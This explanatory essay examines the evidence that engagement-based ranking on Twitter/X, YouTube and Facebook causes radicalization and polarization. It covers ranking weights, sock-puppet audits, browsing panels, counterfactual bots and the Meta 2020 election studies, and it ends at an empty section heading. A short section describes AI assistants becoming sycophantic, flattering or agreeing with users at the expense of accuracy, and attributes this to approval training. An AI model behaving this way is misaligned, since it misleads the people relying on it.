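# Attributing recommender-system harms to engagement optimization, and what the disputes teach about AI assistants

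## Engagement-based ranking and the charge against it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as posts in a Facebook or X feed, suggested videos on YouTube, and clips on TikTok. Most large platforms rank items mainly by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time each item is likely to get from that user. Since about 2018, critics have accused this ranking of polarizing the public, drawing some users into extremism and rewarding anger. Defenders of the platforms, and a fair number of outside researchers, reply that users bring their own tastes and hostilities to the platforms. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now face a similar accusation, with critics saying that they flatter and mislead people because companies trained them on users' approval. In both cases, people outside a company attribute a harm to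 what the company's software optimizes, and have to make their case while the company holds most of the evidence.

### How a feed ranker works

The older reverse-chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without making predictions. Researchers usually compare algorithmic feeds with it. Engagement-based ranking orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, reply or share. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021), which describes Twitter data for researchers, counts four actions as engagement: a like, a reply, a retweet (passing a post on to one's own followers) and a quote (passing it on with a comment). Other services use different measures. TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment on it, according to a December 2021 report cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction,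 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, is the most detailed public example because the company released much of its ranking code that March. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how that version worked. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A simple statistical model narrowed the pool. A neural network then used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate the probability that the user would reply to, retweet or like each remaining post, among other actions. Finally, the system combined each post's probabilities into a single score and sorted the posts by score. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit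 of X*, found a similar structure in the 2025 code, with some 1,700 candidates. They also describe filters that remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that the system has flagged as unsafe, and a mixing stage that inserts advertisements.

The step that combines the probabilities is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over the kinds of action. Each probability is a forecast about one user and one post, which a model learned from past behaviour. Each weight is a number that the company chooses, and it fixes how much one such action counts. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights were not in the released code at all. Twitter changed them too often to keep them there, and had to publish them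 separately. The trade publication Social Media Today gives these values, and Li and Gao give the same figure for a reply, along with those for a retweet and a like:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 |
| Click into the conversation, with a like or reply there | 11 |
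| Click into the conversation and a stay of two minutes or more | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |

Predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also carried a high weight and pushed a post down.

This example compares two posts, using invented probabilities and counting only likes and replies. Post A is a pleasant photograph that the user has a 0.10 chance of liking and a 0.01 chance of replying to. Post B is a provocative opinion that the user has a 0.04 chance of liking and a 0.03 chance of replying to.

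- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.425

Post B scores more than twice as high as Post A because of the weights, although it is predicted to get fewer reactions overall (0.07 per viewing, against 0.11). With these probabilities, B scores higher whenever a reply counts for more than three times as much as a like, and under the published weights a reply counted for 27 times as much. If Twitter had weighted the two actions equally, A would have scored higher.

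The weights change over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 retweets, double the ratio in the table, most likely because it draws on an earlier version of the file, which Twitter updated soon after the release. Li and Gao report that X published new weights in August 2026, lowering the reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If a like still counts for 0.5, as the explainer *A Like Is Worth 0.5* states, post B still scores higher, by 0.17 to 0.10.

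A heavy weight on replies in such a table need not mean a quarrelsome feed, because a reply may be an insult, a correction or a thank-you, and the formula treats them alike. Li and Gao class replies as the more thoughtful kind of engagement, because a reply takes reading and writing while a retweet takes one click. They compared posts about the 2024 US election that had drawn equal total engagement. Among the replies, retweets and quotes that a post received, replies made up 33.0% on average when the post linked to a low-credibility source and 46.4% when it linked to a mainstream one. In that sample, a heavy reply weight would not by itself have ranked the low-credibility sources higher. Li and Gao blame the way the formula adds its terms together, which lets a post that few people are likely to answer make up the difference with likes and retweets.

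The engagement objective is the quantity that a company designs its ranking to raise, as distinct from the filters, boosts and other machinery around it. In the Twitter example, the objective is the weighted sum, though the company usually has a further aim in raising that sum. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a ranker, to find the version that best keeps users coming back. "Optimizing for engagement" can therefore mean increasing the actions in the formula or increasing the return visits for which the company tuned the formula, and critics do not always specify which they mean.

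Platforms have a case for ranking of this kind. Twitter's engineers, writing in 2019 on the blog of a machine-learning library, TensorFlow (2019), reported that by the company's metrics and its user surveys people were more satisfied when the best posts came first, and that they had more conversations and were likelier to return. The last two findings are partly circular, since conversations and return visits are what the ranking aims at. What people click on is their revealed preference. Their stated preference is what they say they want to see, and the two can differ. Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the posts at the top of their ranked feed and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political posts that the ranker had picked lower than the chronological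 ones, by 0.18. (A standard deviation, or SD, is the typical spread of an outcome, and researchers use it as a common unit for the size of effects; both of these are small.)

### How the charge arose

The best-known version of the accusation concerns YouTube. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* dates it to the months after the 2016 US presidential election, when evidence mounted that the site's recommendations could lead viewers to extremist and hateful videos. In the critics' account, a viewer starts with an ordinary political video, and the system, which favours whatever will hold attention, recommends something a little stronger. The viewer watches it, the system treats that as a sign of interest, and after enough rounds the viewer reaches conspiracy theories or white nationalism. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial,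 extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) quotes descriptions of YouTube as a "long-term addiction machine" and as "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". It also cites an estimate that YouTube's algorithm recommends over 70% of what people watch there, which explains why so many found the idea plausible.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it was changing its feed's objective to favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and relatives. Critics objected that quarrels start conversations too, and some Facebook staff raised the same worry in internal documents that became public in 2021.

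In early 2019, YouTube responded to its critics by announcing changes to reduce recommendations of "borderline content and content that could misinform users in harmful ways". It later claimed that watch time for racist, sexist and otherwise prejudiced material through recommendations had fallen by at least half, though, as Popular Science observes, little public evidence supports that figure. The accounts that made the charge famous describe the recommender before these changes, while most of the careful measurements were made afterward. One team combined a survey with the browsing records of 1,181 Americans from the second half of 2020 and concluded that recommendations did not necessarily funnel people down rabbit holes. It named the 2019 changes as a possible reason, so the result does not show whether the earlier critics were wrong about the earlier system.

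Another argument, from psychology, does not depend on any one platform. William Brady and his co-authors, whom Milli and colleagues quote, hold that people have a learned or evolved bias towards prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional material. A ranker that optimizes for attention will learn this bias from the data and cater to it. Other researchers add that quick or passive actions, such as lingering on a video, reflect impulse more than judgement, so a model trained on them learns the impulses. These arguments depend on what users would have chosen on reflection. If a user who could curate the feed post by post, at leisure, would still pick the furious posts, then the ranker has served the user's taste, and a critic who still objects must object to that taste or to its effect on other people.

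### Exposure, radicalization and polarization

Participants in the debate often conflate three harms and treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Exposure to extreme content covers how many extremist videos a recommender offers, to whom, and how many of them people watch. Radicalization is a person's movement over time towards extreme beliefs or towards accepting violence in support of them. Polarization is the moving apart of camps within a population, which may happen on policy or in their feelings about each other. Much of the recent research measures those feelings as affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the opposing one. A respondent who gives her own party 80 on a 100-point scale of warmth and the other party 25 has a gap of 55.

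Any of these can occur without the others. A feed full of elected politicians insulting one another could widen the affective gap without containing any extremists. A person may watch an extremist channel for years because he already agreed with it; the study of 2020 browsing found that exposure to such channels was concentrated in a small group of people who were already predisposed to them. Radicalization can also be serious without noticeably changing an average. Some 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, according to reports that Popular Science cites. If the site radicalized one in 10,000 of them, and each moved the full length of a 100-point attitude scale, the country would have about 24,700 new extremists, but the national average would shift by only a hundredth of a point, which no survey could detect. Average polarization, even when a study finds no change in it, is therefore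 weak evidence about how many people were radicalized, and vice versa.

Even findings about exposure depend on which measure is used. Haroon and colleagues used scripted accounts (sock puppets), which follow fixed viewing rules, to record what the platform recommended to them. Recommendations leaned towards the account's own political side. Along a trail of successive recommendations, the videos grew only slightly more extreme in their ideological slant, while a growing though still small share came from conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels. These data would give some support to opposite headlines, but neither could be about radicalization in the strict sense, because scripted accounts have no attitudes.

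### The causal chain and its rivals

Blaming an engagement objective for a change in people's politics means claiming a chain of causes and effects. The objective affects the ranking of posts, and the ranking affects users' exposure, meaning which posts they see. Exposure affects their behaviour, such as what they click, share and write, and whom they follow. Exposure and behaviour together then affect their attitudes, both what they think and how they feel about other people. Each step is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened to the same user without the suspected cause. Nobody can observe that, so each research method substitutes a comparison, such as a similar user with a different feed or the same user in a different month.

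Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and effects tend to shrink from one step to the next. If each step is linear and nothing else intervenes, the effects multiply. In an invented example, a new ranking raises a user's exposure to hostile posts by 0.5 SD, and each SD of exposure raises hostility by 0.1 SD, so the ranking raises hostility by 0.05 SD. Researchers could then correctly report a substantial effect on feeds and almost none on attitudes.

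At every step, another cause could have produced the same observation. Between objective and ranking, that cause is the owner's choices. The order of a feed depends on more than predicted engagement. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes heuristics and other algorithms that also influenced Twitter's final ranking. In 2023 the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, though Narayanan warns in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. Critics have accused Elon Musk, who owns X, of increasing his own reach and that of accounts close to his views, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Under earlier management, many conservatives believed that the company was restricting their reach. If a feed favours one party, a deliberate adjustment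 would explain that as well as engagement would, but it would call for a quite different remedy.

What users see also depends on whom they follow and on what other people post. A ranker can only order the posts in its pool of candidates. Someone who follows many angry columnists will see angry posts however the feed is ordered, and when most posts about a subject are angry, a chronological feed will contain mostly angry posts on it too. Several early studies found that emotional posts draw more engagement and took this as evidence of ranking's effects. Milli and colleagues object that the posts may have done well because users had chosen to follow emotional accounts. Comparing a user's ranked feed with a chronological feed from the same accounts removes most of that problem. The comparison does not show that the user disliked the result, since people may prefer the more heated posts from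 the accounts they follow and have no way to tell the platform.

User demand is the main rival explanation for why people watch what they are shown, and an engagement-based ranker makes it unusually hard to rule out. The system shows people what their past behaviour suggests they will click on, so those who already seek out extreme videos will receive more recommendations for them. Their viewing logs would then show a strong association between recommendations and viewing even if the recommendations had no effect. Later studies of YouTube, which Milli and colleagues summarize, found that people also often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites.

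Events outside the platform also affect attitudes. An election campaign, a war or a criminal trial can increase hostility between political parties, even among people who never open the app. In a study that follows users through such a period without a comparison group, the effect of these events will look like an effect of the feed. Causation can also run the other way, because people who already despise the other party will engage with posts that insult it, and the ranker will then show them more of those posts.

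These rival explanations are not wholly independent of the ranker. Over months, users come to follow accounts the feed has shown them, and authors who notice what gets an audience write more of it. Whom users follow and what posts are available therefore depend partly on past ranking. Milli and colleagues name this as a limit of their own comparison, and it affects any experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else goes on posting as before. Such an experiment estimates the ranker's effect on one reader on an otherwise unchanged platform, not its effect on the platform as a whole. A critic can always say that the real damage lies in what the experiment held fixed, and may be right, but that claim needs evidence too.

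### The same charge against AI assistants

Approval optimization is the training of an AI assistant towards responses that users or raters mark as good. In a common form, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with a high predicted verdict. Predicted approval plays the same role here as predicted engagement does in a feed. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An outsider who blames approval optimization for sycophancy and its consequences has to establish the same causal chain as for a feed, even though the connection seems obvious because people like to hear that they are right. The chain is that the approval objective changed how the model responds, users therefore received different answers, the answers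 changed what they did, and the answers and actions together changed what they believe. The rival explanations are also similar. Users may ask leading questions and want agreement, the human writing in the training data contains plenty of deference, the developer may have instructed the assistant to be warm, and a false belief may have come from a friend or a news site. An assistant has no reverse-chronological feed to serve as a comparison. The closest equivalent is the same model without the approval training, which only the developer has for most commercial assistants.

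## Testing the charge with scripted accounts and browsing records

Researchers outside YouTube mainly study its recommendations in two ways. In an audit, they use scripted accounts to record what the site recommends. This can show what the recommender offers an account with a known history, but not whether a person would watch it. In a browsing panel, volunteers let software log what they watch, but the logs usually don't show what the site offered them or what they would have watched without its recommendations. Audits have tended to implicate the algorithm, while panels have tended to implicate users. Much of the dispute arises because the research teams made different comparisons.

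### Scripted accounts

Haroon and colleagues, who ran about 100,000 scripted accounts, went through the steps that such an audit needs:

1. Choose the seed videos that will give the accounts a history and a starting point. The team took 23,735 videos from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists and sorted them into five groups, from very left to very right.
2. Train the accounts. Each one watched 100 random videos from a single group, for 30 seconds each.
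3. Fix a rule for following recommendations. The script recorded the eight videos at the top of the account's homepage. It then opened one of the training videos and kept accepting the video that YouTube listed as "up next", for 20 steps, as happens when a viewer leaves autoplay on.
4. Label the recommended videos by political slant and by type of channel.
5. Compare the labels between groups of accounts, and between the start and the end of each trail.

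Much depends on the labels. To score a video, the team looked up who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures whom those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 45 such figures on the right and 5 on the left, its slant was 40/50, or 0.8, and a slant of 0.6 or more counted as very right. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that the method may be sensitive to sparse data, as when few people tweeted about a video. To identify conspiracy theories and extremism, Haroon and colleagues used earlier researchers' lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. The lists include white identitarians and promoters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but also socialists and religious conservatives, so a recommended channel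 can be "problematic" without being extremist.

The top homepage recommendation leaned left 77% of the time for very-left accounts and right 81.7% of the time for very-right ones. Following the trail of recommendations made less difference. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, but very-left accounts got no such increase in very-left videos. Within an account's own category, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones.

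Problematic channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts met at least one. That share is largely the result of a small chance repeated over many steps. An account with a 2% chance of meeting such a channel at each of 20 steps has a one-in-three chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). Training made less difference here than the rabbit-hole story would suggest. Very-right accounts received 22,146 recommendations to problematic channels out of some 1.54 million, or 1.4%, and centrist accounts received 16,101 out of 1.60 million, or 1.0%, which is about 70% of the very-right rate.

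Centrist accounts were also more likely to see a right-leaning video at the top of the homepage than a centrist one (44% versus 30%), and accounts that had watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos got recommendations that slanted heavily to the right. Haroon and colleagues interpret this as right-wing bias in the algorithm, but a simpler cause would produce the same numbers. If right-wing videos on YouTube are more numerous or hold viewers longer, a ranker that predicts viewing will favour them. An audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it records only the system's output.

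Scripted accounts also follow every recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their trails show what would happen to people who did the same, and that they had no data on what real users click. Megan Brown's team, whose 2022 audit Liu and colleagues summarize, instead had participants log into their own accounts and click through more than 20 recommendations by a fixed rule. The audit therefore used real account histories, though participants still didn't choose what to click. The slant of the videos correlated only modestly with the participants' own ideology, and the videos leaned centre-right for everyone.

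### Why the early studies disagreed

The first large studies of radicalization on YouTube reached different conclusions. Ledwich and Zaitsev, in *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), simulated logged-out visitors and argued against the claim that the site's recommendations radicalize people. Ribeiro and co-authors, in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), found signs of a path to extreme channels, mainly in the comments under videos. According to Liu and colleagues, the study covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million commenters. People who commented on channels of the "alt-lite" or the "intellectual dark web", two less extreme groups that oppose progressive politics, were more likely to comment later on channels of the white-nationalist "alt-right".

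Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, suggested that the two teams may have disagreed because of their methods. Simulating logged-out visitors cannot test whether the recommender gradually leads a particular viewer toward radical content, because those visitors have no viewing history. Comment histories follow real people over time, but they cannot be used to tell whether someone moved between channels because of recommendations or because of a change of mind. The two teams' results do not contradict each other. Ribeiro's team also collected YouTube's recommendations and found many that led from the milder channels to the alt-right, but none that led there directly from mainstream news. Haroon and colleagues reasonably cite the Ribeiro paper as evidence both for and against the rabbit hole.

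Counting papers does not settle the question either. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender, but "implicated" is a broad term here. One of the six showed that a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one within two clicks. This shows that a path exists, but not how many people take it.

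### Browsing panels

In a panel study, people let a company or a research team log their browsing. The researchers find the YouTube videos in each person's log, label the channel behind each one, and divide the log into sessions of nearly continuous viewing. They check which page the person had open just before an extreme video, whether viewing grows more extreme within a session or over the months, and what the person visits on other sites. If recommendations were pulling people towards the extremes, long sessions should tend to end with more extreme videos than they began with. People who were following their own tastes should show the same tastes elsewhere in their browsing.

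Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans on a panel run by the ratings company Nielsen, from January 2016 to December 2019. People whose political viewing on YouTube was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users, compared with 0.63% for the mainstream left. The far-right group shrank slightly after the end of 2016, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The team estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right material in an average month. "Anti-woke" channels, which the team defined by their opposition to progressive causes, grew faster, from 0.31% of viewing time to 1.02%.

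The sessions showed no drift towards either extreme. People reached far-right videos by many routes, and recommendations could plausibly account for only a fraction of the views. Those who watched far-right, right-wing or anti-woke videos also visited far-right sites outside YouTube. The team found no clear evidence that anti-woke channels led people to the far right, and concluded that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences. Few other data in this dispute cover the years when critics first made the charge. But Nielsen's logs did not include the recommendations on the screen, so YouTube may have offered more extreme videos than people chose to watch without this appearing in the logs.

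In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) also recorded the recommendations. Their 1,181 participants installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including the recommended videos (usually 20) and the subscribe button, which showed whether the viewer already followed the channel. The study ran from July to December 2020, and participants stayed in it for a median of 133 days. Viewers of extremist channels are rare in an ordinary sample, so the team also recruited heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed high racial resentment or hostile sexism in earlier surveys. The team then weighted the results to reflect the adult population.

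The team used expert lists of 290 "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. A small group of participants with high racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing on both kinds of channel. These viewers often already subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Only 3% of participants who did not subscribe to any such channel watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

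The apparent size of the audience depends on the threshold. A browser plug-in study that the *Systematic review* covers found that 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel, whereas 0.05% of Nielsen's panel had viewing that was mainly far-right. The first figure includes anyone who opened a single video, while the second includes only habitual viewers. Three percent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, but many of them would have watched nothing that most people call extremist, because the alternative list includes the podcaster Joe Rogan, whose channel alone accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels. Chen and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on how often the rabbit hole occurs.

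A harder problem is that no panel can exclude the influence of recommendations made before logging began. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of demand, which is reasonable for 2020. But a participant may have subscribed in 2017 because YouTube recommended the channel, and every later visit would still count as the participant's own choice. The same problem applies to resentment, which the team could measure before the recorded viewing but not before the participants' first years on YouTube. Chen and colleagues concede that the people most susceptible to radicalization may have been radicalized before 2019.

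### Counterfactual bots

Neither audits nor panels supply a counterfactual of the kind that the charge requires. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, published in 2024, tried to supply one with scripted accounts that copy real people. The experiment went as follows:

1. Take real viewing histories. From Nielsen's panel for October 2021 to December 2022, the team drew sequences of 120 consecutive videos. It selected 125, of which 93 came from people with a mostly far-right news diet and 32 from centrists.
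2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos of one person's sequence, so that YouTube has the same information about all four.
3. Separate the bots. The control bot goes on to the 60 videos that the person really watched next. The others let the recommender choose: one always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 there, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
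4. Score every video for partisanship, and subtract the average for each recommender-led bot from the average for the control bot. A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender did.
5. Repeat the whole run, up to three times, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) report in the preprint of the same paper that they created more than 150 Google accounts and cleared an account's viewing history before reusing it. Each bot watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes. In trial runs, recommendations matched the viewing history differently for logged-out browsing than for logged-in accounts. This is a reason for caution about audits such as Haroon and colleagues', whose accounts were not signed in.

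The gap was positive under all three rules. The regression estimated a basic gap of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video. The videos' scores had an SD of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so ten such videos widened it by roughly a third of an SD. The differences were small for centrists. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots moved through the 60 videos, which is further evidence against a steady slide. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and for bots that also subscribed to the heaviest far-right viewers' favourite channels.

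In the Nielsen panel, people who watched two to four far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them afterwards, either because the recommender responded too strongly to the burst or because the viewers had become more interested. To find out which, the team had the same bots watch identical bursts and then follow recommendations. The real people went on to more partisan videos than the bots did, so the team attributed the later viewing to the change in interest.

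Another experiment measured how long the recommender keeps using a viewer's old history after their taste changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the far-right history ran to 120 videos, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer. A person who tires of far-right videos can therefore get rid of most of the recommendations fairly quickly if they actually watch 30 other videos, as the bots were programmed to do. The bots also fit several months of viewing into two or three days.

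### Which baseline

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating role. Whether "moderating" is the right word depends on whether its recommendations are compared with what the user chooses to watch or with what a neutral account is shown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the videos a user watches are partisan. A bot with the same history that follows only recommendations gets 25% partisan videos, and a neutral account with no political history that also follows recommendations gets 15%.

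| Comparison | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bot with the user's history, against the user | 25 − 40 = −15 points | The recommender moderates |
| Bot with the user's history, against the neutral account | 25 − 15 = +10 points | The recommender amplifies |

The −15 means that this user would see less partisan material if they let the recommender make every choice. The +10 means that YouTube recommends more partisan videos to someone with a partisan history than to a newcomer. Both subtractions are correct, so a platform's defenders can truthfully quote the first figure and its critics the second.

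The charge of radicalization depends on what this user would watch on a YouTube without recommendations, with only search, subscriptions and links from elsewhere. The table doesn't include that number. If it were 30%, the recommender would have added 10 points to reach the user's actual 40%, and if it were 50%, the recommender would have taken 10 away. The three measured numbers fit either case. In the bot experiments, too, the control bot copied a person who had been shown recommendations all along, so the viewing that the team counts as preference already includes the influence of recommendations.

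A user can also watch a more partisan mix of videos than the recommender offers while clicking only on its recommendations. If 25% of a 20-video sidebar is partisan, a user who wants only partisan videos has five to choose from. A bot that picks at random from the same sidebar will watch a less partisan mix on average, and the difference depends on both the user's choices and the videos the recommender offered.

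The audits and the bot experiments used different baselines, and once these are explicit, the findings agree better than the conclusions suggest. Haroon and colleagues compared accounts with partisan histories to centrist accounts and found that recommendations leaned towards the account's history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what partisan people went on to watch and found the recommendations less partisan. Their test of how the recommender forgets past viewing also allows a comparison with centrist accounts. Bots that kept watching far-right videos got sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as before, while bots that had switched to moderate videos got what a centrist gets, so the recommender was amplifying partisanship relative to the centrist baseline.

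### Slanted recommendations and opinions

The evidence so far concerns what people are offered and what they watch. To test whether slanted recommendations change opinions, Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube, using real YouTube videos and their recommendations. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a seed video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got balanced recommendations, with two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other. The rest got slanted recommendations, with three on the same side and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a seed video from their own side, and moderates were assigned one at random. Everyone answered questions about the policy about a week before watching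 and again immediately afterwards, and the team combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The four experiments recruited 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos among those chosen fell by 12 percentage points for conservatives, about what random clicking on the altered menu would produce, and rose by 6 points for liberals. Their opinions hardly changed. In the minimum-wage experiment with participants from the polling firm YouGov, the slanted menu left conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the index, and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The other effects on policy opinions were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were nearly all of those on affective polarization and trust in the media.

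These three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so their null results are weak evidence against smaller effects. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the data ruled out shifts much larger than 0.04, which is the shift that would result if 16% of them moved one notch on every five-point question. What people watched on the site could still change their views. Moderates who got the slanted menu ended up slightly more conservative if their seed video was conservative than if it was liberal. The mix of recommendations mattered less than the seed video, perhaps because the slanted menu differed from the balanced one by only one video in four.

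The fourth experiment tested the effect of a rabbit hole, meaning a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. The team had to construct these sequences because, in the recommendations it collected from YouTube, extreme videos led on average to slightly milder ones. It showed 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and participants could not choose what came next. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant ones.

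Slanted recommendations did not reliably keep people watching longer, either. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted menu than with the balanced one. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with the slanted menu. These differences are large compared with the average visit of 23 minutes, and they suggest that a system built to maximize viewing time would serve one-sided politics only to people who like it.

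Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment; the median exposure in comparable studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed was 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of nightly viewing, whose effects the team does not claim to have tested. The team does cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

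### What these methods can miss

Most of this evidence was collected after YouTube's 2019 changes; the counterfactual bots, for instance, ran in early 2023. Testing the older system would require recreating it, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe is impossible. Liu and colleagues tried to address this problem by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. They reasoned that if a heavy slant has little effect, a past system with a heavy slant probably had little effect too. The argument is somewhat convincing for short sessions on ordinary policy questions. The Nielsen records of 2016 to 2019 are the best evidence here of how the earlier recommender affected people over several years. They favor viewers' own tastes as the explanation but can't rule out the recommender.

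Liu and colleagues also excluded the material that worried critics most, including white nationalism, pro-ISIS videos and vaccine scepticism, for ethical reasons, since a successful experiment would have radicalized its participants. They chose the minimum wage partly because opinion on it divides less along party lines and might move more easily. A recommender that did not shift people's views on wages could still introduce a few of them to a movement they would not otherwise have found.

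Average effects would not reveal a small susceptible minority. The smallest shift in the average policy index that any of the first three experiments could reliably detect was 0.02, and to produce it, 4% of participants would each have to move half the length of the scale. Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but susceptible viewers may not differ from others in any of these ways. The bot experiments deliberately included more histories from the heaviest far-right viewers but still had only 17 in the most extreme group.

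Larger samples may not be available. Liu and colleagues had difficulty finding enough suitable participants on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and through YouGov, and suspect they were near the limit of how many people will sit through an experiment this long. They write that controlled experiments may never identify any effects smaller than those their study could detect.

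## Experiments run with the company's cooperation

A platform's owner can test what people would have seen and thought under a different ranker by giving a random group of users a different feed and leaving everyone else's unchanged. Scripted accounts and browsing logs cannot show this. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran such experiments with a team of outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. The experiments changed people's feeds a great deal but barely changed their political attitudes, and researchers still disagree about how conclusive that result is.

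### How the partnership divided control

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues to join them. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes the terms of their work with Meta. The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings. The academic lead authors had the final say on the text. The team also preregistered its analyses, filing its hypotheses and methods before it had the data.

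Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who followed the project for three years as its independent observer. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not want the arrangement copied, because the academics had "independence by permission". His account and the published terms together give this division:

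| Matter | The academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chose the questions and methods | Could refuse on the agreed grounds, and would not let the team invent new kinds of feed |
| Data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Kept the raw data on individual users |
| Order of the papers | Agreed to it | Recommended which to finish first |
| Text | Final say | No veto, but free to publicize its own reading |
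| Money | Took none | Paid for the research |

Wagner describes two episodes that readers could not have guessed from the papers. In the first, a group of academics asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing network data would have been possible, since another paper in the project was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. In the second, Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse, which is an innocent reason for the recommendation. The second episode affected which results the public heard about first, but neither episode casts doubt on the numbers in the papers.

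### The chronological-feed experiment

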